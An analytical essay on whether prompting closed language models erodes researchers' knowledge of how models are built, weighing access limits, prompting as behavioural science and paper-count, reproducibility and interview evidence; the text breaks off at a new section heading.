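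A model's answers also depend on parts of the system that are less visible to users. Chat products put instructions before the user's words, and small changes in wording can alter the answers considerably. Most companies don't publish these instructions, though Anthropic publishes some of Claude's. The rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities also affects the text, and companies generally don't state which rule they use.

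Developers who use an API directly can leave out the optional tools and write their own instructions. This removes much of the doubt about whether the model used a calculator, though they still have to trust the owner about what else happens on the server. Their control has shrunk in other ways. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature, and users can't turn off its reasoning, the working it writes before it answers. A monitoring system may also stop a conversation for review during agent work. Anthropic also keeps reasoning always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and a request to turn it off returns an error.

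In the multiplication test, the researcher therefore can't separate what the model can do without written reasoning from what it can do with it. If the question is whether the system multiplies correctly, it is fair to count the reasoning as the model's own work, since the same weights normally produce both the reasoning and the answer. But a researcher who wants to compare the system with an older model that had to answer immediately still needs to separate the two.

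A researcher could evaluate a closed product as a whole if its version stayed fixed, which is what a buyer usually needs. The researcher could find that one product multiplies better than another but could not explain why. With open weights, the researcher can run the model without a calculator or hidden instructions, and so evaluate the model itself and compare it with others. To find out what a filter or search tool contributes, the researcher needs open versions of those parts too.

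### The information restriction problem

The text a closed model returns leaves out much of what the model computed. Suppose a model correctly answers 4042 when asked for 47 × 86. It may have given that answer a probability of 99%, or it may have given it 51% and a wrong answer 49%. The model is more reliable at this multiplication in the first case, but a user who sees only one reply can't tell which case it is.

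The difference matters more where mistakes are dangerous. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the system was in its first suggestion. Most methods of estimating this use the model's probabilities. Asking the model how confident it is only produces more text, which is not guaranteed to reflect those probabilities.

Tests of grammar run into the same difficulty. The most reliable test compares the probabilities of two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The probability of a sentence is the product

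p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third token, given the first two) × …

and a model that has learned agreement should give the first sentence the higher value. Someone with text alone has to ask the model which sentence is grammatical. That is a different task, since plenty of people speak grammatically but do badly on questions about grammar. Earlier studies suggest that the change favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, and so could make closed models look better than most open ones.

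Sometimes the informative continuation is one the model would hardly ever write. In another example, Marissa forgets to bring her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater to use instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the filling, even if both probabilities are low.

Such tests are possible with a closed model when the answers are common and the API samples tokens in a known way, although Michaelov and colleagues call them impossible. A researcher can ask the same question 100 times and count the replies. If an answer has a true probability of 51%, the resulting estimate will usually be within about ten points of it. But if a continuation has a probability of one in ten thousand, the researcher would need about 10,000 requests, on average, to see it once.

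Some APIs also return probabilities for the most likely tokens, usually as logarithms called logprobs. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old, that gives the probability of any token the user chooses. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows that GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, accepts a request for the top 20. Newer models offer less. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, from January 2026, a developer wanted to use the probabilities to judge how far to trust a program that sorted items into categories. They were available only with reasoning turned off, and they disappeared when the developer also asked for answers in a fixed format. GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is always on, doesn't provide them.

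Companies have also withdrawn the full text of models' reasoning. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, the Claude 4 models returned a summary instead. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Mythos Preview returned no reasoning text unless the developer asked for a summary, and Anthropic has made this the default for Claude 5 and later models. If a model gets 47 × 86 wrong, the full reasoning might show that it worked out 47 × 80 and 47 × 6 correctly but made a mistake adding them, which a summary may omit.

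The API returns the reasoning in encrypted form so that the developer can send it back with the next message. For some accounts, Anthropic now rejects a request if the developer has edited anything that came before the encrypted part. A researcher with such an account can't change a number in the original question, keep the model's earlier reasoning, and test whether the next answer follows the changed question or the earlier reasoning. Even the complete reasoning text would still be model output, so a researcher would have to check it against the model's internal workings before treating it as a record of them.

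### Right answers and how the model gets them

A claim that a model has an ability is often also a claim about how it gets its answers. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026), a paper on simulated societies, quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning about inferring a method from its results. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, since log(ab) = log a + log b. Engineers once carried such sticks as slide rules, but most people don't multiply that way.

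A model could also answer from memory. There are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so 162 worksheets of 50 problems could contain every one. La Malfa and colleagues point out that hundreds of sheets of two-digit addition are available online. Testers can't rule out memorization by keeping their own test off the internet, because other people have published the same sums. A company may also train its next model on customers' prompts, including the test itself, unless the customers have opted out.

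Open weights give the researcher the full probabilities and the internal states, but checking whether the sums were in the training data requires the data itself. The researcher also needs checkpoints to find out when in training the ability appeared, and several training runs from different random starting points to find out whether it depended on chance. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples of fully open models.

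Their conclusions come to this:

| What the researcher wants to establish | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A system did this at least once | Enough | Enough |
| A solution is correct, where others can check it | Enough | Enough |
| How well a model performs | Only with a stable version | Enough |
| How two models compare | Only with stable versions and a way to separate model from product | Enough |
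| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its outputs | Only if the owner also supplies the missing information | Enough |
| Which internal computations produce the behaviour | Not enough | Sometimes enough; may also need training data or code |

The last column is a little too favorable. As Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge, an unknown overlap between training and test data can distort any model's score, even if its weights are open.

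In the invented example, the researcher can safely write that a particular product answered 270 of 300 problems correctly on a particular date. That result is still useful because it proves that such a system can exist and gives other researchers a level to aim for. When a closed model writes a mathematical proof, a reader can check the proof without knowing anything about the model. Michaelov and colleagues also prefer closed models for research on how AI affects people, because those are the products people use.

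They are stricter about everything else. They tell researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and think reviewers may reject a paper that uses a closed model without justifying its conclusions. This could discourage some reasonable work. A score from a dated version of a closed model is decent evidence about next week's version, which may be what a policy-maker or hospital needs to know about, though it is weak evidence about next year's.

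### Prompting as a behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, think that researchers undervalue what they can learn by prompting. They compare a language model to a new organism that people have trained rather than programmed. They argue that if we met intelligent aliens, playing simple card games with them would teach us things that would be hard to learn by dissection.

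Some researchers blame prompting's low reputation on a confusion between two activities. Prompt engineering is the search for wording that works best for one model and one task, without trying to explain why it works. Prompt science uses a model's inputs and outputs to find and test regularities, so its claims must be falsifiable. One such claim is that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt raises a model's score on mathematics problems.

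Holtzman and Tan's best case for prompting includes its role in the development of reasoning models. In 2022 researchers found that models did better at mathematics when the examples in the prompt showed the working, and then that a short instruction alone could produce the effect. Companies later trained models to reason at length before answering. Holtzman and Tan complain that the field renamed the discovery "inference-time compute" and stopped calling it prompting. They also credit prompting with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and with constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the revisions.

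These histories are better evidence for the value of prompting than for the value of closed models. OpenAI's researchers reported in-context learning in GPT-3, a model they had built. Constitutional AI starts with prompts but ends by changing the model's weights. In both cases, the people writing the prompts also had access to the layers below the interface.

A study of ciphers is closer to what an outsider can do. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns A into D. After an early study of GPT-4 reported many striking new abilities, other researchers varied such tasks systematically and found that the model could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same one. It also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. Someone who knew a general method should find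 a shift of 11 no harder than one of 13. The researchers had therefore learned something about how the model did the task, and about its training data, from prompts alone.

The same approach would help with the multiplication test. A slide rule gets the first digits right and the last ones wrong, while someone who forgets to carry is off by a round number such as 10 or 100. A model working from memory should do better on common problems than on rare ones of the same difficulty. A researcher could therefore use the model's errors to rule out some methods, which would not be possible from correct answers alone.

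Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, had already proposed a measure of such behavioural knowledge. They treat a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input. The value of the rule is the uncertainty it removes:

information gained = H(output) − H(output, given the rule's prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model answers "prime" to half of a set of numbers and "not prime" to the rest, so that its answer carries one bit of uncertainty. A rule that predicts either answer correctly 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits, so it is worth 0.53. They add that a perfect copy of a model with no randomness would predict everything and explain nothing. A good rule must also be simple enough to teach us something.

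Holtzman and Tan defend prompting against several objections. They argue that when altering a comma changes the results, prompt engineering becomes harder but scientists have more to study, because the change shows that the model has learned something about commas. They also argue that researchers can check whether a finding about one model holds for others, and that the effect of step-by-step reasoning has held across many families of large models.

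They don't want to replace interpretability. They borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, which separates what a system does and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Prompting works best for studying what a system does and why, interpretability works best for studying the parts, and both can help with the procedure. They concede that interpretability has succeeded completely on a small scale. Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and worked out exactly how one of them did it. The network turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. Later researchers found that other networks learn a different method for the same task. Two networks can therefore give the same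 correct answers but work differently inside, and someone who sees only those answers can't tell which method each one uses.

Holtzman and Tan overstate their case when they write that interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". Anthropic's finding that Claude plans many words ahead is hard to reconcile with that claim. Their argument about size is stronger, since researchers have completely explained only small networks doing simple tasks, while anyone can prompt a model of any size.

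### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Prompting is useful because opening a model up is not enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a related belief among many neuroscientists, that they mainly lacked the data to understand brains. They applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers. A simulation gave them the state of every wire and of all 3,510 transistors they studied while the chip started up one of three video games.

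One experiment in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled a chip's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting. Disabling any one of about as many others made no difference, and 186 were each necessary for only one game. The transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, which a particular game may or may not need when it starts, so a neuroscientist who concluded from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors would be wrong.

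Other methods gave equally plausible results. The activity of some transistors followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, though they had no direct part in producing it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections and missed others. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second of simulation, but their analysis did not produce the account of instructions, registers and adders that electrical engineering students learn.

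The study shows that complete access doesn't guarantee understanding, but it doesn't show that access is useless. Jonas and Kording caution that a brain is not a processor, and a language model isn't one either. They also think they would have done better if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, or had known to look for adders. The researchers who explained how networks do clock arithmetic had both advantages, because their networks did only one task and mathematicians have long known that it can be done by adding angles. An outsider with only a joystick would not have discovered the chip's adders either.

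### Where the two positions conflict

Holtzman and Tan are mainly arguing against people who think that a rigorous statement about a language model has to be about its weights. Michaelov and colleagues accept behavioural research but object that closed models are poor subjects for it. Holtzman and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2023, when they called open models a necessary condition for their kind of science, though they also said that even if every company released its models tomorrow, we still couldn't explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, because we can't explain how anyone does. Researchers can repeat an experiment exactly on an open model, whereas the owner of a closed model may quietly correct a behaviour once someone has reported it, so studying the model can change it.

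Researchers disagree about what to study. Michaelov and colleagues want to separate the model from the product around it. Replying to a similar demand, Holtzman and Tan argue that a language model is only a set of probabilities and gives no answers until someone adds a prompt and a way of choosing tokens, so they think researchers should evaluate the whole combination. They are right that a model never answers without a prompt, but an experimenter also needs to know what the prompt was. When a company adds hidden instructions, the experimenter doesn't know the full prompt, so Holtzman and Tan's argument is also a reason to prefer open models.

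Holtzman and Tan have the stronger argument about findings that hold for many models. Nobody needs the original 2022 models to check that step-by-step reasoning helps, because researchers have found the effect in many others. The versioning problem is serious for claims about one particular model but much less so for claims about language models in general. Michaelov and colleagues pay little attention to this difference.

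A careful researcher can gain a good deal of behavioural knowledge and some clues about mechanism through an interface, but very little of the construction knowledge that Liang fears researchers are losing. The cipher study suggests which texts were common in GPT-4's training data, but a student could not learn how to clean that data or keep a training run stable by prompting the model. Open weights would not be enough either, unless the training code and data came with them.

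## Which models researchers use: evidence from counting papers

Authors usually name the models they ran, so if researchers who once trained models now only prompt closed ones, their papers should show the change. For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), Dong, Locatelli and colleagues collected those names from 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, dated from 2018 to 24 June 2026. Liang's claim is about the researchers who wrote these papers.

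The team gave the text of each paper to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and asked it to list every model the authors had run themselves, not those they had only cited, with a quotation as evidence. A set of rules then sorted the names into closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, open-weight large language models, and the older downloadable models of BERT's generation. The team checked 425 of the extracted models against the original papers and found 94.6% of them correct. Because this check started from Gemma's list, it is better evidence that the list contains few false entries than that it is complete. The team also repeated the process with a second model, Qwen, and the results matched 96.7% of the time.

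Of the 42,019 papers published since the start of 2023, 47.8% used at least one closed model from the three companies and 53.6% used at least one open-weight model. OpenAI's models appear in 95% of the closed-model papers. The categories overlap, since one paper may compare GPT-4 with several open-weight models and a version of BERT. Averages over three and a half years also hide a rapid change, which is clearest at the field's three main conferences:

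| Papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 2,430 | 3,139 | 4,955 | 2,650 |
| Used a closed model | 33% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Used an open-weight large language model | 23% | 67% | 82% | 88% |
| Used a model of BERT's generation | 82% | 59% | 44% | 31% |

The share of papers using closed models almost doubled in one year and then levelled off, while the share using open-weight models kept rising. If 88% of the 2026 papers used an open-weight model, at most 12% relied only on closed models, and at least 53% used both kinds. In 2025, when Liang's lecture described researchers who "just prompt a proprietary model", at most 18% relied only on closed models. Taken literally, Liang's description fits only a small minority of recent papers at these conferences.

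The last row gives Liang more support. BERT and its relatives were the models that researchers typically downloaded and fine-tuned, and the share of papers using them has fallen by more than half. But the number of those papers changed little, from about 2,000 in 2023 to 1,850 in 2024 and 2,200 in 2025, the last complete year. The older practice lost its dominance mainly because the conferences doubled in size. This resembles the invented example of a field in which the share of people who can build a model falls even though their number doesn't fall.

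Most of the open-weight models are small enough to study closely. Models with seven or eight billion weights make up 44% of the open-weight mentions for which a size is known. At two bytes per weight, an eight-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good GPU, so researchers can usually look inside it or train it further.

An earlier count found a larger share for closed models. Xu, Ding and Bu (2025), in *Position*, found 6,198 preprints up to June 2024 that named particular language models in their titles or abstracts. Of these, 48% named only closed models, 37% only open ones and 15% both. Papers on human-computer interaction leaned towards closed models and papers on machine learning towards open ones, perhaps because machine-learning researchers care more about training. However, a title is a poor guide to which models researchers used, since someone who tests GPT-4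 against four open-weight models may well put only GPT-4 in the title.

Dong and colleagues also compared countries, and their results slightly support the idea that some researchers use an API because they can't afford the hardware for anything else. In 2025, countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher had, on average, about 32% more income per person. The share using closed models was less strongly linked to wealth that year, as one would expect if an API lets people do without their own hardware. In 2024, though, the link was stronger for closed models (27%) than for open-weight ones (20%), so the pattern may not be stable.

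### Experiments on models that no longer exist

Of the papers that used a closed model, 71.6% used at least one version that its owner had since deprecated, meaning the company had announced its withdrawal. In 34.3% of them, the owner had already shut down at least one of the models. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used from the three companies was still available. The number of papers affected by deprecation nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

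These figures are as of 24 June 2026. OpenAI had scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the first version of GPT-4o to shut down on 23 October. The names GPT-4 and GPT-4o each appear in about 6,500 papers, so if OpenAI kept to that schedule, the share of papers with at least one model that has been shut down is now probably well above a third.

A more exact count is hard because only 14% of the closed-model mentions give an exact version. For many of the others, Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole model family. They call their totals lower bounds because some names, such as plain "ChatGPT", match no dated release. Loose matches can also make the totals too high. For example, OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o's May 2024 version but left the August version running, so if a paper says only "GPT-4o", readers can't tell which of the two it used.

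Authors who leave out a hosted model's version number may not know how much the model can change under one name, or they may equally be doing it out of habit. Authors are careless about open-weight models too, leaving out the size in 19% of mentions, even though two sizes of Llama can behave very differently.

Retired models are only one obstacle to repeating an experiment. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the team could get the code to run for only five. Dong and colleagues cite this work as finding that none of 85 studies could be fully reproduced, which greatly overstates the size of the test.

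The team repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, or until it had spent $500 on that experiment. It reproduced most of the results of two papers and failed with the other three. One of those three had reported that GPT-4 translated programs from Python into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time, but in the team's 15 repetitions, the average never rose above 56%. The original researchers hadn't recorded which version they used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. The gap may come from the version, the code or something else.

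Thirty-five of the 85 papers came without code or data, and another 15 had material too incomplete to repair. Eight didn't name the model they used. Withdrawn models were a problem in at least four of the 18 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined closely. The team names this as the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. The other obstacles, such as missing scripts and unrecorded software versions, were already familiar from earlier research on software.

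Researchers tend to stop using older models even when they can still access them. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traced 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them. It defines a model's lifespan as how long the yearly number of papers using it stays above half its peak. For each year later that a model was released, it reached its peak 27% sooner and had a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released three years after another would last 46% as long (0.77³). Whether the weights were open made little difference, although people can keep an open-weight model and rerun it later.

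The exact rate is less certain than the direction. The method fits a parabola to each model's yearly counts, and the data stop at the end of 2025, so a model released in 2023 has at most three counts. A parabola can pass exactly through any three points, so the fit can't test the curve's shape for the newest models. The data also end too early to show the peak of a 2023 model that takes four years to reach it. When Trišović reran the analysis without the models that had the shortest records, the effect was somewhat weaker but still clear.

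When models turn over quickly, a researcher who spends a year learning how one model responds to different prompts may find that colleagues have moved on by the time the paper appears. But knowledge of how tokenizers and attention work carries over to the next model, so faster turnover should increase the incentive to learn the lower layers. Researchers who must keep moving their work to new models may, however, have less time to do so.

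### Customising compared with plain use

None of these counts separates researchers who prompt a model from those who train it further. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so across all of science in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*. They followed 1,629 foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that people can adapt to many tasks, through 522,248 papers. Many of these models work on images or proteins. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model from OpenAI, to classify the sentences around each citation by whether the paper mentioned the cited model as background, used it unchanged, or customised it by training its weights further. They then estimated how often these classifications were wrong and corrected their totals.

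Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have had open weights. Closed models started from almost nothing, but their plain use grew about 140-fold between 2020 and 2023, or 423% a year, while the plain use of open models roughly doubled. The 78% is consistent with the finding that nearly half of language papers use a closed model, because the two figures measure different things. The 78% is a share of models adopted across all of science up to 2024, where 62% of model use involved vision models. The language figure is a share of papers that used at least one closed model.

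The team's figures also show how customising has grown relative to plain use:

| Share of all scientific papers | 2016 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a foundation model unchanged | 0.05% | 1.1% | 22 times |
| Customised a foundation model | 0.004% | 0.3% | 75 times |
| Customising papers per 100 plain-use papers | 8 | 27 | 3.4 times |

These numbers are rounded, so the last row is approximate. Even with the least favourable rounding, the ratio more than doubles, from 10 to 22.

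Across science as a whole, customising models grew faster than plain use over these eight years. One would expect the opposite from Liang's timeline, which runs from training to fine-tuning to prompting. Many scientists found that a ready-made model didn't do what they needed, so they changed its weights. This complicates the claim that convenient tools draw researchers away from the technology.

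The result is uncertain partly because the 2016 figure is only four papers in 100,000 (0.004%). In the team's check, the classifier misclassified about 1.8% of background sentences as customising. In 2016, 0.19% of papers mentioned a foundation model only as background. If 1.8% of those were misclassified, about 0.003% of all papers would be wrongly counted as customising a model, nearly as much as the figure itself. The team's correction is meant to remove such mistakes, but a figure this small depends heavily on how good the correction is.

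The ratio may also have started to fall. The team estimates that 60,500 papers used a foundation model and 20,700 customised one in 2023. That is 34 customising papers for every 100 plain-use papers, compared with 27 in 2024. Liang would predict such a drop in the second year after ChatGPT's release. But this is a single year's change, and the database was still missing some papers from 2024.

Linguistics and computer science are closer to Liang's subject than science as a whole. In linguistics, where 38% of papers adopted a foundation model in 2024, customising grew by 40% a year over three years and plain use by 26%. In computer science, both grew at almost the same rate. Of the linguistics papers that adopted a model, 47% customised it, both over the whole period from 2019 to 2024 and since 2023. For computer science, the figures are 41% and 40%. These percentages are hard to reconcile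 with the all-science figures, which imply that only about 21% of adopting papers customised a model in 2024, so the lack of change in them is more informative than their levels. The steady shares give no evidence that researchers in these two fields had stopped fine-tuning by 2024.

Customising also requires less knowledge than it once did. Software libraries have reduced fine-tuning to a few lines of code, and some companies will fine-tune a closed model for a customer who uploads examples and never sees the weights. Trišović and colleagues count 18% of closed-model adoptions and 40% of open-model adoptions as customised. People who fine-tune a model this way must think about training data, which people who only prompt can avoid, but they may know little about what the training does.

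The team also found that in 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average model developers built that year. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one, and nearly three-quarters of the adopted models had fewer than a billion weights. As the title of their paper suggests, the team regards this as a loss, because larger models can do more, and papers that use them appear in more influential journals and attract more citations. The links with journals and citations may exist only because well-funded groups can afford both large models and ambitious research.

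The size gap both helps and hinders understanding. A scientist with one GPU can retrain a model of 300 million weights, examine its internal states and repeat the work next year, none of which is possible with a closed frontier model. But the findings may not hold for models a thousand times larger, as the changing compute requirements of attention and feed-forward layers illustrated. Researchers could come to understand small models very well while fewer of them have any experience with the models that most people use.

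### More shared code, and a smaller share of theory

Published code helps people learn how a method works. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined all 56,800 main papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for details such as links to code and the hardware used, then checked a random sample of 160 papers by hand. Among papers reporting experiments, the share that offered code and used public data rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

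From these figures they estimate that independent teams could reproduce 64% of the experimental papers from 2024, compared with 28% for 2014. The estimate borrows two success rates from an earlier study, 86% for papers with both code and data and 33% for papers with public data only:

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The earlier study's rates come from six successes in seven attempts and five in 15, so the estimate is much less precise than it looks. Coakley and colleagues also counted code as available if the paper linked to it, without following the link. Angermeir and colleagues could run only five of 18 promising packages, which suggests that many of those links lead to incomplete code.

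Still, the growth in shared code is too large to be an illusion, and it is evidence against the idea that the field is becoming more closed. A student in 2024 could find far more working examples of how researchers train and test models than a student in 2014. How much this helps depends on what the code does. If a paper's experiment consists of sending prompts to GPT-4, even its complete code can contain nothing about how GPT-4 works.

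Coakley and colleagues also found that theoretical papers fell from 10% of the total in 2014 to 6% in 2024, after a peak of 15% in 2015. The number of theoretical papers still rose, from about 120 to about 720, because the five conferences grew from 1,206 papers to 12,026. The share fell because experimental work grew even faster, not because researchers retreated from trying to understand why methods work.

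The share of papers classed as theoretical also doesn't measure how well researchers understand language models. Theoretical papers are mathematical work without experiments, such as a proof that a training method will eventually settle on an answer, and much of it has nothing to do with language. A paper that traces how a trained model plans its words counts as experimental, so the number of interpretability papers could multiply while the theoretical share kept falling.

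### What a model's name reveals about the researcher

The use of a closed model proves little about the people using it, as Coakley and colleagues illustrate. They are specialists in machine learning, and they compared 17 models before choosing Gemini for its price, speed and accuracy. They rejected the three models with open weights because the team had too few GPUs to process so many papers in a reasonable time. They expected to pay about $222 for Gemini to read all 56,800 papers. One drawback of their choice is that Google had scheduled Gemini 2.5 Flash for shutdown on 16 October 2026, four months after their study of reproducibility appeared. Dong and colleagues, who had four Nvidia H200 GPUs, did a similar job with an open-weight model that anyone can still download.

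In other papers the closed model may have a minor role. Researchers use GPT-4 to label training data for their own models, to grade another model's answers, or as a baseline for their own system. Dong and colleagues didn't record what each model was used for, so they counted a paper as a closed-model paper whether its researchers trained a new model and compared it with GPT-4 or only wrote prompts.

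Using an open-weight model is just as weak a sign of understanding. A researcher can download Llama with a few lines of code, send it questions and read the answers without looking at the weights. Many companies also host open-weight models behind an API, so the researcher doesn't even need to download them. In 2026, 88% of conference papers used an open-weight model. The researchers could have looked inside it, but nobody has counted how many did.

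The method also misses much of the work that would most directly show that researchers know how to build models. Dong and colleagues sorted models using rules based on known names, and excluded one-off systems that matched no rule as noise. Many of these were probably models that researchers built for their own papers. The data also begin in 2018, when BERT appeared, whereas Liang's timeline starts a year earlier with researchers who trained their own models from scratch. The counts therefore can't show how common it was for researchers to train their own models, or how far that practice has declined.

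A paper is also the work of a group, and 58% of papers in the ACL Anthology have authors from more than one institution. One member of a team may understand the model while four others write prompts and analyse results. If teams have come to depend more on such a member, the share of researchers with construction knowledge could have fallen without any change in the models their papers name.

A more useful count would follow the same researchers from year to year and record whether they trained a model, fine-tuned one, studied how one works internally or only prompted one. Even this would only show what they did, which depends on their budget and research question as well as their knowledge. Someone who trained models in 2018 and prompts them in 2026 may have forgotten how to train one or may have no reason to do it again, and finding out which would require asking them.

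## What researchers say in interviews, and whether research has narrowed

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, asked 26 natural language processing researchers how their field had changed since they entered it. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, and participants often brought up ChatGPT, which came out in the first month, and GPT-4, which came out in March.

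The team chose people from a mix of employers, career stages and research areas, and asked them to recommend others. Of those invited, 82% agreed. About two-thirds worked at universities and the rest in industry. The interviews lasted 58 minutes on average and followed a guide with questions about the start of each person's career and then about the present, including the software and computing power they used. Team members labelled passages by theme and agreed on a common set of labels. A colleague who had not been at the interview then applied them.

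This method is good for finding out what people have noticed, but not how many have noticed it. The paper usually attributes a view to "many" or "several" participants without giving a number. Everyone interviewed had published at least three papers, and only one person worked outside the United States. The team didn't hear from people who had given up on the field or had just entered it.

### Shared software, then shared models

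Participants remembered using their own research group's software or writing new code for each project. One recalled spending "like 90% of our time re-implementing papers". Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch then took over much of this work, and more authors released code that others could run. After BERT appeared, the company Hugging Face made it easy to download trained models, and researchers began to share the models as well as the tools. One participant said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do".

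The team checked these memories against the ACL Anthology. In 2021, 46.7% of its papers cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year: the one that introduced the transformer, the attention-based network behind current language models (27% in 2021), and GloVe, an earlier way of turning words into vectors (21% in 2019). The team acknowledges that a paper can cite BERT without using it. The number of people publishing in the archive rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, so most of the field's current members arrived after the shared tools did, or not long before.

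Gururaja and colleagues conclude that most researchers have lost control over design decisions. Researchers can choose among a few well-established models, but other people have already decided how those models are built, and their choices are hard to change. One industry researcher thought this was normal for a maturing science and compared it to physicists sharing one Large Hadron Collider, saying "computer science is getting to have its CERN moment now". But the collider is a public project, and most participants doubted that experiments on closed models were scientifically valid.

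One participant used to urge students to implement methods from scratch to understand every detail, but had stopped because "it's just too complicated". Others said research moves too fast for them to study the code properly. The first participant's account is the interviews' most direct evidence for Liang's claim, because it describes a teacher who stopped passing on knowledge of how to build methods. But it is one teacher's judgement, and about two years later the students in Liang's course were building small language models from scratch.

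Participants also described mistakes caused by relying on code they hadn't examined. One had used a popular evaluation program that silently assumed a certain input format, which led to "massively inflated evaluation numbers" on a well-known dataset. Another discovered an hour before a deadline that the student authors had mistakenly used two different tokenizers in the same system. The group decided that the results were still valid and that fixing the error would only improve them, so they published the paper with the mistake in it. If the tokenizers only split some words differently, the system would lose a little accuracy, but if they numbered their tokens differently, one part of the system would receive meaningless input.

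Research software had errors long before shared libraries existed. A shared library makes errors harder to find because people assume the library is right. However, one correction can reach every user, as with FORTRAN. One participant had found many bugs in PyTorch and Hugging Face's software.

Interviewees said that shared tools let new students get started in a few weeks, where they had once needed six months. Some matched the best published results within an hour of starting on a problem, and teachers could have students with no computing background build language applications by prompting. Many interviewees thought that shared tools had made research easier to reproduce, though one made an exception for "those tech companies who share nothing". Several had taken on larger projects than they could have managed before.

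### The hardware lottery and the software lottery

Gururaja and colleagues call the influence of convenient software on research a "software lottery". They adapt the term from *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay by Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google. Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

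The main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the necessary methods, including backpropagation, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. But ordinary processors carry out complicated instructions one after another and fetch their data through a single channel to memory, while a neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Specialised chips existed but cost too much to develop without a consumer market. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs, designed for graphics and video games, suited these calculations. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

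Hooker's essay already covers software. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI were expected to master LISP or Prolog, languages well suited to logical rules, which were then the main approach to AI. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, so most people who built them used lower-level languages such as C++. According to Hooker, the rule-based approach stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the existing tools so easily.

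Hooker concedes that it is hard to prove an idea lost for this reason. Hooker's best recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other chips optimised for matrix multiplication, and no one can tell how well it would have done on chips designed for it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips optimised for transformers may likewise be holding back text diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage step by step and might prove better in the long run.

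One of Hooker's remedies is software that lets researchers state what they want to compute and then adapts the program to each type of chip. This would make unusual ideas easier to try, but Hooker notes that it would also move people further from implementation details. An abstraction layer can therefore widen the range of ideas researchers try while reducing what they know about the level below.

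### How a convenient layer changes which questions are cheap

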